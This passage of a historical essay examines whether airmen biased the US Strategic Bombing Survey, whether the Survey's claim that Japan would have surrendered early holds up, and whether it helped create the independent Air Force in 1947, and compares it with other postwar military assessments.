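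Meilinger gives weight to Arnold's insistence on objectivity. In April 1944 Spaatz drafted a memorandum for Arnold to send to the President, promising not to influence the conclusions and asking to hear about any mistakes. Gentile doubts that the airmen could have meant this while they were arranging the inquiry to suit themselves. But Arnold may well have wanted honest answers about which attacks had failed without wanting anyone to ask whether the whole campaign had been worthwhile.

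Meilinger also quotes D'Olier's statement, made on 1 April 1945, that the airmen had never shown "the slightest inclination to interfere with us". By then the airmen had shaped the questions and the divisions, and the directors had not yet begun to fight over the final report. D'Olier's statement is good evidence about the months in between, when Survey teams were collecting data in Europe.

### Morale as a factor in production

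The choice of question particularly affected the study of morale. When the planners asked for suggestions, the air inspector proposed studying morale "as it affected war production". The Morale Division similarly named war production as the crucial place to look for the effects of low morale, and it asked whether depression and defeatism had reduced industrial output.

The division recorded changes in how people felt, for instance in captured letters, of which 14% directly expressed lowered morale. But when it judged whether the bombing had been decisive, it relied mainly on how people worked, and it found that discouraged workers were "not necessarily unproductive workers". Suppose a machinist in Essen lost his home in a raid, decided that the war was lost and stopped believing anything his government told him. If he still came to work and made as many parts as before, the bombing had no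 effect by this measure.

The Survey could instead have asked whether fear and exhaustion among the public might have pushed Germany's leaders towards peace. That would have required a fuller study of how the regime made decisions and what might have divided it. The answer might still have been no, because the police state kept such tight control. Ball found Speer's testimony about the Hamburg raids "curious". The strategist Bernard Brodie later took the raids' effect more seriously, arguing that the shock of Hamburg suggested what comparable attacks on many cities in rapid succession might have done, though the Allies never tested this.

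The airmen encouraged the Survey to see morale as they did. In May 1945 an intelligence officer of the Eighth Air Force, the main American bomber force in Britain, wrote the Survey a memorandum on the bombing campaign's purpose. He quoted the Casablanca directive of 1943, which set out the aims of the Allies' joint bombing offensive, but left out the words that made "the undermining of the morale of the German people" one of those aims. The British had pursued this aim far more openly than the Americans. Anyone who relied on his version would have judged the British campaign by a standard that its commanders had not fully shared.

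The focus on production also affected how the Survey treated deaths. The Area Studies Division, which Ball directed, listed casualties among the factors that reduced output, because dead and injured workers could not go to the factory. By that standard, the death of a child or a pensioner hardly mattered. The Survey never examined whether bombing cities was moral, although Galbraith later called the fire raids on Japan "an appalling business".

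### The findings the airmen did not want

The best evidence for Meilinger's view is that the Survey published so much that embarrassed the Army Air Forces, including the disappointing results of attacks on ball-bearing production. Galbraith's division even suggested in its report that the raids of 1943 and early 1944 had helped Speer, because the emergency allowed him to force changes on officials and industrialists who had resisted them.

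In September 1945 the directors returned to Washington and found that Charles Cabot, a Massachusetts judge and the Survey's secretary, had drafted the chairman's overall report. Galbraith thought it praised the airmen too much and ignored their failures. He and Ball demanded a new version. Cabot, Perera and General Orvil Anderson, who led the Survey's Military Analysis Division, opposed them. Perera had a personal stake, since his old committee had recommended attacking ball-bearing and aircraft factories and had taken transport off its list of main targets early in 1944. Galbraith largely won and wrote most of the published text.

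This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the airmen controlled the directors, but it does not contradict Gentile's main claim. Those in the Survey who criticized the ball-bearing attacks thought the bombers should have hit railways, oil and power stations instead. Before the war, the airmen's own instructors had taught that bombing would succeed if planners found the right industries. A report that the planners had found them too late was awkward for Perera, but it confirmed the theory. Criticism of particular targets troubled Anderson much less. He wanted a statement about the future of air power, and the published report included one, along with the verdict that Allied air power had been "decisive". Gentile credits Anderson with getting this passage in. Galbraith's own divisional report had nothing like it.

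Gentile notes that the Survey judged Spaatz's work mostly favourably and, like Spaatz, preferred precision bombing to area attacks. Yet the Air & Space Forces Association repeats a story that Spaatz refused to read it. If the story is true, he may have expected to dislike the Survey.

### Anderson and Ofstie in the Pacific

In Japan the Survey had to assess the Navy's aircraft as well as the Army's, and each service had an officer inside the inquiry to defend its interests. Anderson represented the Army Air Forces and Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie the Navy. For twenty years they had taken opposite sides on whether to create a separate air force. In 1924 Ofstie told a congressional committee that the Navy could defend the country and that a separate air force was unnecessary. A year later Anderson testified in support of General William Mitchell, the leading advocate of a separate air force, whom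 the Army was court-martialling for publicly criticising his superiors.

Nitze, now the Survey's vice-chairman, wrote most of the Pacific summary and revised it at least five times between January and June 1946, while both officers pressed him for changes. Gentile judges that the final version strongly favoured the Army Air Forces. It dropped some of the drafts' favourable statements about carrier aircraft, strongly implied that conventional bombing had forced Japan to surrender, and called for a separate "third establishment" for air power. Ofstie still had some success, since the summary credited submarines with more than half of Japan's shipping losses.

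Anderson's division then produced its own report, *Air Campaigns of the Pacific War*, which concluded that air power had "dominated" every part of that war and would be the dominant force in future wars. Nitze and Ofstie objected to its bombastic tone, but D'Olier let Anderson publish it.

The chairman, D'Olier, is a serious problem for MacIsaac's view that civilian leadership made the Survey objective. D'Olier was a civilian, yet Gentile considers him probably the member most biased towards the air force. He agreed with a former adviser to the airmen that the Survey was the most persuasive case anyone had made for air power. Nitze, also a civilian, tried to stop Anderson's report. His attempt supports Meilinger's point about the directors' independence, but D'Olier, as chairman, had the final say.

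### Testing the early-surrender statement

The Survey said that Japan would "certainly" have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bomb. It based this partly on interviews with Japanese leaders, and cited their testimony in support. Barton Bernstein and Robert Newman each reexamined that evidence in 1995, and both concluded that it did not support the Survey's confidence. Prince Konoye, a former prime minister, was guessing, as any witness would have been, but he had told the Survey that without the bomb the war would probably have lasted through all of 1945.

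Nitze also had a personal stake in the Survey's conclusions. After meetings in Washington in June 1945, the Survey's directors received instructions to write an alternative plan for bombing Japan. Nitze finished it in July, and Spaatz took it with him to the Pacific, intending to carry it out. It called for precise attacks on transport and electric power instead of burning cities. The war ended before anyone could try it. When Nitze wrote the summary a few months later, he was not a neutral judge of the bombing campaign, because he had proposed an alternative to it. He regretted in the summary that the bombers had not attacked the railways sooner, and he may have been right.

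The statement has had defenders since. *Ending the Pacific War* (2009), an article from FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, reports the argument by critics of the atomic bombings that Japan's situation was hopeless, that its leaders knew this and were trying to surrender, and that American leaders knew it too. The Survey's production and shipping figures strongly support the first claim, but they cannot show what Japan's leaders believed or intended.

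Edward Fuller returned to the economic evidence in 2023, arguing that the bombs were unnecessary because Japan was so much weaker than the United States. Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, replies that figures for oil and aircraft alone cannot establish how long a government would have kept fighting. Leaders may deny the facts, or care more about keeping power and avoiding punishment than about their people's suffering, so historians must also study what they said and did at the time. The Survey's own report on Japan's war economy had made a similar point. It called the recognition of defeat "a political act" and said its timing depended only partly on the actual situation.

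This evidence is difficult to interpret. On 12 August 1945 Japan's navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, called the atomic bombs and Soviet entry "gifts from the gods" because they allowed the government to end the war without admitting that conditions at home were the reason. Fuller reads this as evidence that fear of unrest was already driving the leaders towards peace. The historian Sadao Asada used a similar statement to argue the opposite, that the bomb gave them a public excuse they would otherwise have lacked. If the leaders did need an excuse, the Survey's scenario excluded the two they used, the atomic bombs and Soviet entry.

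Bernstein himself thinks Japan might well have surrendered before November if the United States had changed its terms and waited for the Soviet Union to enter the war, while keeping up the blockade and bombing. This gives the Survey only limited support, because the Survey claimed that Japan would have surrendered even without Soviet entry, and its forecast did not assume new terms. He also objects to calling the bombs unnecessary without counting the people who would have died during a delay. He cites an estimate by Newman that about 100,000 people were dying each week, many of them civilians on the Asian mainland. At that rate, eleven more weeks of war, from mid-August to the end of October, would have meant over a million deaths.

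Gentile also suspects that the Survey neglected how far the threat of invasion influenced the Japanese government. This omission would have suited airmen who wanted to show that bombers could win a war without an Army landing, as well as an investigator who had believed this since June. We cannot tell from the published statement alone whether the airmen's interests or the investigator's earlier belief had more influence.

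### How to find bias in the record

If members of the Survey had falsified its results, the published figures would disagree with the plant records behind them, or reports with unwelcome conclusions would be missing. Gentile does not allege falsification, and Galbraith's criticisms were published. To answer more firmly, someone would have to trace the figures in a sample of the reports back to the German and Japanese documents.

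A report can be biased in its choice of questions even if every figure in it is correct. A historian has to look for this bias in the papers from before the inquiry began, where someone may have proposed a question and someone else rejected it, as happened to Upton. Another clue is a missing comparison. A report that ranks oil plants, railways and ball-bearing factories as targets can teach readers how to bomb better, but they won't learn from it whether to buy bombers unless it also covers what the same money would have achieved in another service.

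Pressure during the writing shows in the drafts. The tables may stay the same while praise for one service disappears or a cautious sentence about one campaign becomes a general claim about air power. Minutes and letters can show who asked for each change. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether Nitze cut a passage on carriers because Anderson pressed him or because he found it was wrong.

Prior belief is harder to detect, because a sincere investigator may leave no sign of having ignored evidence. It helps to know when the investigator first reached the conclusion and what the witnesses said afterwards. Members of the Survey said in June 1945 that Japan could be made to surrender without an invasion. They questioned Konoye that autumn, and his answer did not make them less certain.

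## Did the Survey bring about the independent Air Force of 1947?

It is hard to show that the Survey caused the decision to create an independent Air Force rather than justified it, because most of the people who mattered had taken a position before the Survey published anything relevant. Congress created a third service a year after the Survey's Pacific summary called for one in July 1946, but the earlier positions suggest that the Survey was less influential than this timing implies. Most of the dates for those positions come from *Toward Independence* (Wolk, 1996), a short history published by the Air Force.

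| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 June 1941 | The War Department creates the Army Air Forces |
| March 1942 | The Army Air Forces become equal to the Army's ground forces |
| April 1945 | A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommends a separate air force |
| 30 September 1945 | The Survey issues its European summary |
| November 1945 | General Eisenhower testifies for a separate air force |
| 19 December 1945 | President Truman asks Congress for a single defence department with an equal air branch |
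| May 1946 | A Senate committee recommends a bill with equal services |
| Soon after 31 May 1946 | Truman calls for three military departments under one secretary |
| 1 July 1946 | The Survey issues its Pacific summary |
| 26 July 1947 | Truman signs the National Security Act |

### The air arm before the Survey reported

American airmen had wanted their own service since the First World War. Between 1916 and 1920 members of Congress introduced eight bills for a separate department of aeronautics, and none became law. The War Department, which ran the Army, thought aircraft existed mainly to support ground troops.

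The airmen got much of what they wanted during the Second World War without an act of Congress. General Arnold had agreed with General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, to put off the question of independence while the country built up its air strength. In return, Marshall tried to give Arnold "all the power I could". Arnold sat on the Joint Chiefs of Staff beside the heads of the Army and the Navy. From April 1944 he also commanded the B-29 force that bombed Japan, so the generals and admirals running the Pacific war could not divert its aircraft to their own battles.

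The Army Air Forces were therefore almost a third service by the time Stimson set up the Survey. But their position was temporary, because it depended on wartime powers that would lapse six months after the end of the war. The war legally continued after the fighting stopped, so the deadline did not fall in early 1946. Whatever the Survey found, Congress would eventually have to make the new arrangement permanent or let the airmen return to Army control.

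Officials were considering a separate air force well before the war ended. In April 1944 Robert Lovett, the Assistant Secretary of War for Air, told a congressional committee that the country should have one after the war and that the Navy should keep its fleet's aircraft. Congress adopted roughly this division in 1947.

In May 1944 the Joint Chiefs appointed a committee of Army and Navy officers to study the same question. The committee spent ten months collecting the opinions of commanders in Washington and overseas. In April 1945 everyone on it except the chairman, Admiral James Richardson, recommended a single defence department and an air force equal to the Army and the Navy. The majority included a rear admiral. Their main argument was that a theatre commander could not combine his Army and Navy units as efficiently as he wanted, because they answered to separate departments at home.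 The committee reached this view five months before the Survey issued its first summary.

### What Truman asked for

In his message of 19 December 1945, Truman mainly asked Congress to combine the War and Navy Departments into one Department of National Defense. He gave nine reasons. In the text published by the Truman Library (1945), "parity for air power" comes fifth, after a common plan and budget, savings on supplies, better coordination with the rest of the government and stronger civilian control.

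Truman argued that air power now had responsibilities equal to those of land and sea power. He said it could have parity "in one department or in three, but not in two". With two departments, the airmen would remain in the Army's department. With three, three cabinet members would speak for rival services, and the President would have to settle their disputes himself. Truman thought one department "infinitely to be preferred".

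He wanted three "coordinated branches" within one department, for land, naval and air forces, each with an Assistant Secretary and its own commander. The Navy would keep the Marine Corps and its "carrier, ship, and water-based aviation". He left the Navy's land-based aircraft off this list, and the services went on to quarrel over them for more than a year. The air branch would have been free of the Army but less independent than the Air Force of 1947, which had its own department and secretary.

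Truman supported parity by citing the equal standing that air forces had already held within the main wartime commands. He supported a single department largely by citing Pearl Harbor, where the Army and the Navy had no settled habit of working together. He did not mention the Survey or what bombing had done to German industry.

Truman knew about the Survey, since he had asked it in August to study the war against Japan. Its European findings had been public for some weeks, and *Time* magazine covered them on 5 November under the headline "Awesome and Frightful", according to the Air & Space Forces Association. They may have raised his opinion of air power. But he told Congress that "further studies of the general problem would serve no useful purpose" while the Survey's investigators were still finishing their fieldwork in Japan. He was referring to studies of how to organise the departments,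 not to research on bombing. Still, if he had wanted the Survey's evidence before deciding where the air arm belonged, he could have waited for the study he had ordered four months earlier.

Truman also said that one of the strongest convictions he brought to the presidency was that the country's "antiquated defense setup" had to be reorganised. If he remembered correctly, he held this view by April 1945, when he took office.

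### The "third establishment"

On 1 July 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey recommended a department of common defence in which a "third establishment" would be equal to the Army and the Navy. The third establishment would have primary responsibility for long-range attack by aircraft or guided missile, and for defending American cities and industries against such attacks. It would also control all other air units except carrier aircraft and any land-based units that would be more effective within the Army or the Navy.

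Gentile writes that the third establishment became the United States Air Force under the Act of 1947. The Survey was more cautious. It said that the new body's mission "would differ considerably from that of an autonomous air force" and would require broader experience than the Army Air Forces had so far needed. This was partly because the mission included passive defence, such as shelters, evacuation and the dispersal of industry. The Survey believed that known methods of this kind could cut civilian casualties to a twentieth or less. Truman's 1947 list of the new Air Force's functions included strategic bombing and air defence but, on Wolk's account, nothing like this programme for civilians.

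The recommendation also came late. The Survey noted that Congress was already considering legislation. In May 1946 the Senate Military Affairs Committee had recommended a bill for a single department with equal services. Soon after 31 May, Truman told Secretary of War Robert Patterson and Secretary of the Navy James Forrestal to draft a law with three military departments, each under its own civilian secretary, and a Secretary of National Defense above them. This plan was closer to the eventual Act than his December message, and he settled on it before the Survey published its recommendation. Some officials may have known what the Survey would recommend, because Nitze had been revising drafts of the Pacific summary since January, but nobody in Wolk's account of the negotiations cites those drafts.

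The similarity between the Survey's proposal and the Act is poor evidence of influence, because the idea already had powerful supporters. Lovett had proposed the same basic division in 1944, and the Joint Chiefs' committee had recommended a separate air force in 1945.

### The evidence for influence

The airmen hoped the Survey would help them, and Arnold expected it to shape national policy. On the day Stimson established the Survey, Arnold wrote to another general that its prominent civilians would "carry weight beyond the sphere of the Army Air Forces". The letter appears in *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey and Air Force Doctrine*, a thesis by an Air Force officer (McMullen, 2001). McMullen defends the Survey's honesty but has no doubt that the leaders of the Army Air Forces wanted it to educate the public and help them win independence.

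Airmen could quote the Survey's longer European report, also dated September 1945, which said that the facts about air power "must govern the place accorded air power" in plans for national defence. That sentence did not specify what the place should be, but airmen could show it to congressmen as the opinion of bankers, lawyers and economists, whose own careers did not depend on an air force.

The most direct testimony that the reports affected the legislation comes from D'Olier, the Survey's chairman. On 25 July 1947, the day before Truman signed the Act, he wrote to Nitze that Patterson had told him how important the reports had been to unification. The Survey's report had come up "repeatedly after many hearings", particularly its insistence on unifying the services.

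D'Olier was an interested witness, since he was praising his own inquiry and had favoured the airmen during it. He was also repeating Patterson's account of what other people had said. Patterson had campaigned for unification and may have been generous to an ally at a moment of success. Even if D'Olier reported him exactly, the letter shows only that people mentioned the Survey, and they may have cited it to defend a position they already held. D'Olier also credited the Survey's support for unification and did not claim that its findings on bombing had persuaded anyone to create a separate air force.

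The letter makes it likely that people cited the Survey in the debate, because D'Olier would have had little reason to invent such a specific remark for a colleague. To show that the Survey also won support for the bill, a historian would have to find an undecided member of Congress who gave it as a reason for backing the bill. Both houses passed the bill by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted.

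Wolk describes the negotiations and the legislation without giving the Survey any part in them. As an Air Force historian, he had good reason to mention a study that praised air power, so his silence is some evidence that the Survey was not central. The evidence is weak because his booklet has fewer than 40 pages.

### Why the Army let its airmen go

The Army's consent explains much more about the Air Force's independence than the Survey does. The War Department had been the main obstacle to a separate air force between the wars, but by 1945 its leading generals supported one. In November 1945 Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in western Europe, argued for a separate air force before the Senate Military Affairs Committee. He said that the Normandy landing would have been "fantastic" without an air force able to intervene in the ground battle, and that it would have been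 "criminal" to attempt it without faith in that power.

Eisenhower was praising air support for troops, which was the role the prewar Army had wanted to limit its aircraft to. The airmen, however, had built their case for independence on attacking an enemy's economy. By the time Eisenhower testified, the Survey had published its assessment of the wartime campaign to do that, but he based his argument on the battle he had commanded. He also expected small peacetime budgets and wanted all three services to present their needs together.

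Eisenhower's support also had practical effects. In 1946, General Lauris Norstad, the airmen's chief planner, moved at Eisenhower's request to the War Department's most important planning post, where he could negotiate with the Navy on behalf of the whole Army.

The airmen had also taken part in wartime joint planning as near equals for several years, which helped their case because Congress no longer had to imagine something new when it considered an independent air force.

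### The atomic bomb and the drive to unify the services

The atomic bomb was an obvious argument for air power. Army Air Forces B-29s had dropped both bombs, and Arnold believed that they had opened an era in which air power, conventional and atomic, would dominate. The Survey estimated that an atomic bomb made a single bomber 50 to 250 times as destructive, depending on the target. Reading about Hiroshima was enough to convince a senator that aircraft mattered, even without the Survey's two hundred reports on Germany.

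The Joint Chiefs' committee had recommended a separate air force almost four months before Hiroshima, so the bomb cannot have been the original reason for creating one. The bomb probably helped the airmen win support from Congress and the public. It also strengthened the case for long-range bombing within the air arm.

The drive to unify the services probably did more than the Survey to determine when the Air Force became independent. Airmen had failed for a quarter of a century to get a law creating a separate service. After the war their cause became part of a larger reform that the President wanted for other reasons, including the failures before Pearl Harbor and the services' competition for money. Once Congress was redesigning the whole defence establishment, the airmen no longer had to persuade it to take up their case on its own, but they had to wait while the Army and the Navy argued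 about the rest of the bill.

### What the Navy opposed and what it won

The Navy's main objections had little to do with how well bombers had performed, so the Survey's findings, such as its report on the oil plant at Leuna, could not have resolved them. Admiral Richardson admitted that his chief worry was that a new air force would take the Navy's aircraft. This was plausible because Britain had merged its naval air service into the Royal Air Force in 1918. Naval leaders also feared that the Army would try to take over the Marine Corps, and they expected a single powerful secretary to cut the Navy's requests without understanding sea power.

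Forrestal told the White House that he was "so opposed to the fundamental concept" of Truman's message that he had nothing helpful to say about it. On 31 May 1946 he and Patterson reported that they agreed on eight points, mainly about creating agencies. They still disagreed about a single department, a separate air force, the Navy's land-based aircraft and the Marine Corps.

Forrestal then replaced his negotiator, Vice Admiral Arthur Radford, whom even the Navy considered a hard-liner, with Vice Admiral Forrest Sherman, who did not object to a separate air force. Sherman and Norstad began work in July, first on a plan for joint commands overseas, which Truman approved in December, and then on a draft law and a list of each service's functions. Radford later said that the two men had "removed the impasse between the services". Truman sent their compromise to Congress in February 1947.

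The Navy had to accept an independent Air Force, but it won much of what it wanted in return. It kept the Marine Corps and its own aviation, including land-based aircraft for reconnaissance, hunting submarines and protecting shipping. General Spaatz had called these aircraft a duplication of the airmen's work. His deputy, General Ira Eaker, complained that the National Security Act "legitimized four military air forces".

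The Navy also prevented the creation of a strong Secretary of Defense. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had its own department and secretary. These secretaries kept every power that the Act did not expressly give to the Secretary of Defense, and they could appeal directly to the President. Patterson declined the new post for financial reasons, so Truman gave it to Forrestal, who had done the most to weaken it.

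This compromise is evidence against the Survey's influence on the form of the Act. The Survey had recommended a department "capable of clear and effective decision at the top", and D'Olier was proud that people had remembered its insistence on unification. The Act instead created a secretary who could coordinate the services but had limited authority to overrule them. The Navy's resistance explains that limited authority far better than anything in the Survey's reports.

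It also explains most of the delay between Truman's message and the Act. Sherman, the admiral Forrestal chose to work with Norstad, already accepted a separate air force, and the rest of the bargain concerned naval aircraft, the Marines and the powers of the secretary of defense. The Survey's Pacific summary, published in the month the two men began work, therefore probably did little to help them agree.

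### Key West and the hearings of 1949

The Act left the services to argue over which targets each could bomb. Truman had assigned strategic bombing to the Air Force by executive order, but the Navy still had carriers and wanted them to be able to launch atomic attacks. At Key West in March 1948, the chiefs agreed with Forrestal that strategic air warfare was primarily the Air Force's job. The Navy would not build a strategic air force, but it could attack any target, even far inland, that mattered to a naval campaign. Each service could read the agreement in its own favour, and it did not settle which of them should get the money for long-range aircraft.

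The dispute became public in 1949. The Air Force wanted more B-36 intercontinental bombers, while the Navy wanted a very large aircraft carrier, which the Secretary of Defense cancelled that April. Wolk, in *The Battle of the B-36*, calls the "Revolt of the Admirals" that followed one of the bitterest public feuds in American military history and traces it to the struggle over unification. In another article, Wolk argues that the bomber and the carrier prompted the quarrel, but that the services were really fighting over their roles.

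Airmen and naval officers both found support in the Survey when Congress held hearings that summer and autumn. Gentile reports that airmen cited the bombing campaigns of the Second World War as proof that air power had revolutionised warfare. Naval officers argued that the Navy should remain the country's first line of defence. Admiral Ofstie, who had represented the Navy on the Survey in Japan, wrote his own history of the Survey, dated 9 September 1949. The date suggests the Navy still thought the Survey's origins worth arguing about.

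Both sides could use the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. Its Pacific summary stated that "no nation can long survive the free exploitation of air weapons over its homeland" and that the threat of immediate retaliation should deter an attack. An Air Force witness could quote either statement in favour of long-range bombers. But the Survey had also predicted that, without new weapons and tactics, heavy bombers like those of the war could not keep operating much beyond the range of protective fighters. An opponent could cite that prediction against a bomber intended to reach the Soviet Union from distant bases.

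The airmen could answer that the B-36 differed from the B-29, and that a few successful attacks with atomic bombs might be enough. By 1949 much of their case rested on deterring the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. The Survey had studied the effects of two atomic bombs on Japanese cities, but it had no evidence about how many bombers would get through Soviet defences.

### What the Survey can explain

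If Stimson had never set up the Survey, Congress would very probably still have created an Air Force at about the same time. Marshall, Eisenhower, Arnold and Truman all had other reasons for wanting one, and the Navy would have demanded much the same concessions in return. The Act's main features also had other sources. The division between the Air Force and naval aviation resembled Lovett's proposal of 1944, and the weak secretary was a concession to the Navy.

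A hostile report might have made more difference than no report. If the Survey had found that strategic bombing wasted resources that ships and troops could have used better, the Navy could have quoted a civilian inquiry commissioned at the airmen's own request, and some members of Congress might have hesitated. Congress would probably still have created a separate service, because Eisenhower's argument for one depended on air support for armies and the committee's on joint command. A hostile report would mainly have weakened the airmen's claim that attacking an enemy's economy should be their central task, though Hiroshima would have limited the damage.

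The Survey may therefore have had more effect on what the Air Force did with its independence than on whether it became independent. Gentile argues that the reports confirmed the airmen's theory of bombing, and that the airmen then applied it in Korea, where it fitted badly. But the airmen had held much the same theory before the Second World War. McMullen looked for the Survey's influence on Air Force doctrine after 1945 and found that the service had followed some of its recommendations and neglected others. Even where doctrine changed as the Survey had advised, he found few documents showing that the Survey was the reason.

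## When have other postwar assessments given, withheld or removed a role?

The airmen of 1947 had so many powerful supporters that their success shows little about what an assessment can do when the outcome is undecided. The five cases below differ in who ordered the assessment, what it found and whether another organisation could do the job.

| Force | Who ordered the assessment | Main finding | Could another organisation do the job? | What happened to the role |
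|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army Air Service, 1919 | An Air Service colonel, through Army intelligence | Bombardment should be an air force's central mission | The Navy could defend the coasts, but nobody else could bomb distant cities | Congress left the Air Service inside the Army |
| British bombers, 1945 | The British government, on a small scale | Attacks on transport achieved more than raids on cities | Not until the Navy had missile submarines | Kept until the 1960s, then passed to the Navy |
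| US Army tank destroyers, 1945 | The Army's command in Europe | Useful units that seldom fought as planned | Yes, tanks could | The Army abolished the branch |
| US strategic bombers after Korea and Vietnam | Nobody ordered a broad civilian-led study | None | Partly, once the United States had long-range missiles | Kept |
| US Air Force, 1991 | The Secretary of the Air Force | A great success, with clear limits | No | Kept |

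### The American bombing survey of 1919

Just after the First World War, Colonel Edgar Gorrell was compiling material on the Air Service's operations in Europe and realised that he needed a study of what bombing had done to Germany. He turned to General Dennis Nolan, an Army intelligence chief. According to Gentile, both men wanted reliable information for the Air Service's "future bombing plans". The conclusion that bombardment should be the central mission of an entire air force went well beyond that purpose. Inspectors in a bombed town can find out what the bombs did there, but not whether bombing was worth more than the air arm's other jobs of observing enemy troops and supporting friendly ones.

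Although the airmen could accept the conclusion, only the War Department and Congress could give them the role, and the generals had learned something different from the war. Wolk quotes General Peyton March, the Army's wartime Chief of Staff, as saying that it was won like every other war, "by men, munitions and morale". Textbooks at Army schools still described observation as the aeroplane's main job. In the Reorganization Act of 1920, Congress recognised the Air Service only as a combat branch of the Army.

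General Mitchell, who campaigned for a separate air force, tried to produce more convincing evidence. In 1921 his bombers sank several obsolete warships off the Virginia coast, including the *Ostfriesland*, a German battleship that people had thought unsinkable. The test showed that bombs could sink a battleship, but the ships were anchored and undefended, so it did not show that bombers could do this in a war. The War Department did not change its mind.

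Several boards then took up the question and disagreed. In 1923 the Lassiter Board recommended a central striking force of aircraft under the Army's general headquarters. In December 1925 the Lampert Committee recommended a single defence department, which implied three equal services. The Morrow Board, appointed by President Coolidge, had opposed a separate air department in November 1925. It argued that no aeroplane could cross an ocean to the United States "with a useful military load" and return, and that none was likely to in the foreseeable future. This argument was about the country's geography and the next war, so it did not depend on what bombing had achieved against German towns in 1918.

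The Army created the central striking force in March 1935, sixteen years after Gorrell's survey, giving the airmen part of the function that the survey had recommended. The force's commander, General Frank Andrews, was responsible for how well the combat units fought, but another general, the Chief of the Air Corps, controlled their money, personnel and equipment.

### Britain's small survey and its bomber force

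British officials had earlier taken great trouble to assess German bombing. In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 55* (2013), the historian Richard Overy traces Britain's decision to burn German cities to its studies of the German raids of 1940 and 1941. The researchers blamed fire for most of the damage. They also found that a ton of bombs destroyed 55 homes in central Birmingham but only 21 in the outer part of the city. Under a new directive issued in July 1941, Bomber Command, the British heavy bomber force, was to devote three-quarters of each month to attacks on working-class and industrial areas.

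But the same research found that nine months of bombing had reduced Britain's economic potential by only an estimated 5%, and that workers in heavily bombed areas had returned to their jobs within days. Officials assumed that Germans would withstand bombing less well than the British, although they had almost no intelligence to support this. The assessment helped give Bomber Command its main wartime role, but only because officials used its findings on how to burn a city and discounted its evidence that bombing had limited effects.

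At the end of the war the Air Ministry wanted a detailed study of its campaign, but Churchill allowed only a modest one, according to Ehlers in *Bombers, 'Butchers,' and Britain's Bête Noire*, a Royal Air Force journal article. Within weeks of the destruction of Dresden in February 1945, Churchill had told Air Chief Marshal Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, to be more discriminating in attacking cities.

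Churchill's attitude cannot fully explain why the survey was small. The Zuckerman Archive's *Planning Committee on Bombing Research. Documents*, a catalogue of the planning committee's papers, dates the committee's terms of reference to 25 June 1945. The catalogue entry for the archive's *Investigation of the effects of the combined bombing offensive* (1945) shows that the committee was still considering the investigation's scope, methods and staff that September, after Churchill had lost a general election and left office.

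The British Bombing Survey Unit started work in June 1945. Its scientific director was Solly Zuckerman, an Oxford anatomist who had studied the effects of bomb blast during the war. According to the catalogue of his papers, the Zuckerman Archive's *British Bombing Survey Unit*, the unit's task was to assess what the Allied air offensive had done to the German war machine, especially to transport, oil and the economy. Its overall report judged attacks on transport much more effective than raids on cities at stopping German production. Zuckerman was not impartial on this question, because he had pressed for attacks on railways before the Normandy landings.

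Ehlers calls the unit's work cursory and mainly statistical, with too little discussion of what the bombing had achieved. But its subjects were more varied than this suggests. The unit had dozens of reports on the interrogation of Speer and wrote studies of German aircraft, submarines and inland transport. According to the Zuckerman Archive's *Report on the effects of strategic air attacks on German towns* (1946), the unit's report on cities covered both morale and production.

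The Air Staff commented on the overall report before it was final. Overy cites comments from January 1947 in which Sir John Slessor, a senior air officer, admitted that early British knowledge of the bombing's effects had rested on "travellers' tales". The government then left the report unpublished. It came out in 1998, according to the reference-book entry *Cox, Sebastian*, so for half a century it could not have persuaded anyone outside official circles.

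Historians still dispute what British bombing achieved. Ehlers estimates that without the Allied attacks that began with the British raids on the Ruhr in 1943, Germany could have built another 30,000 tanks and 55,000 aircraft. The American Survey put the loss of tanks and similar vehicles at only several hundred over ten months. Ehlers includes the effects of steel and component shortages, but these can hardly explain such a large gap. Even at their highest monthly wartime rate, German factories would have needed 16 months to build 30,000 tanks.

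Ehlers makes a stronger case when he counts what Germany moved away from the front. The number of heavy anti-aircraft guns inside Germany rose from 1,700 in early 1940 to 4,500 in early 1943, and by July 1943 only 21% of German fighters faced the Soviet Union. An investigator who looked only at factory output would miss this effect or even misread it, because every extra anti-aircraft gun counts as a rise in German arms production.

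This argument did not decide what the Royal Air Force did next. Ehlers notes that every major British command except Harris's received a campaign ribbon, so Bomber Command was clearly out of favour with politicians. Yet the government soon planned a new generation of jet bombers, the V-bombers, to carry nuclear weapons. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *The Proceedings* recounts that they entered service in the mid-1950s and had the main responsibility for Britain's nuclear deterrent. They lost this role to the Royal Navy's submarines and their Polaris missiles in the 1960s, after the United States cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that the bombers were to have carried. Bomber Command had kept its role for twenty years, and lost it because of a new missile rather than anything that investigators had found in Germany.

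### The end of the tank destroyers

The United States Army formed its tank destroyer battalions after Germany's armoured victories of 1940. A tank destroyer was a mobile anti-tank gun, either towed or mounted on a lightly armoured vehicle. The Army planned to hold the battalions in reserve and rush them to wherever massed German tanks broke through.

By 1944 German commanders in western Europe rarely attacked in that way. American generals therefore attached the battalions to infantry and armoured divisions, which used the guns against bunkers, buildings and small groups of tanks, and often as ordinary artillery. Self-propelled guns proved useful in all these jobs. Towed guns did badly in the Ardennes in December 1944, partly because their crews could not move them fast enough when German armour reached them.

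In 1945 the Army's command in Europe set up a General Board of officers to review its campaigns, and one of the Board's studies dealt with the tank destroyer units. The battalions had a respectable combat record, but the special mission for which the Army had created a separate branch had hardly arisen. Many officers had long believed that the best weapon against a tank was a better tank, and tanks had improved. The M26, which reached Europe early in 1945, had a 90-millimetre gun like that of the newest tank destroyer and much thicker armour.

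The Army disbanded the tank destroyer force by the end of 1946 and later gave infantry divisions tanks of their own. This is the clearest example here of a force losing its role after an assessment. But the Army was discharging most of its soldiers, so a small branch with a doubtful mission and no powerful supporters might have disappeared even without a study. The Army did not have to persuade Congress or another service to disband the force, and many of its officers and crews could transfer to tank units.

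### Korea and Vietnam without a survey

General Glenn Barcus and Robert Stearns, the president of the University of Colorado, led the Air Force's small study of ground support in Korea. The copy Gentile cites is dated 1 August 1951, almost two years before the armistice, so it could not have covered the last part of the air war.

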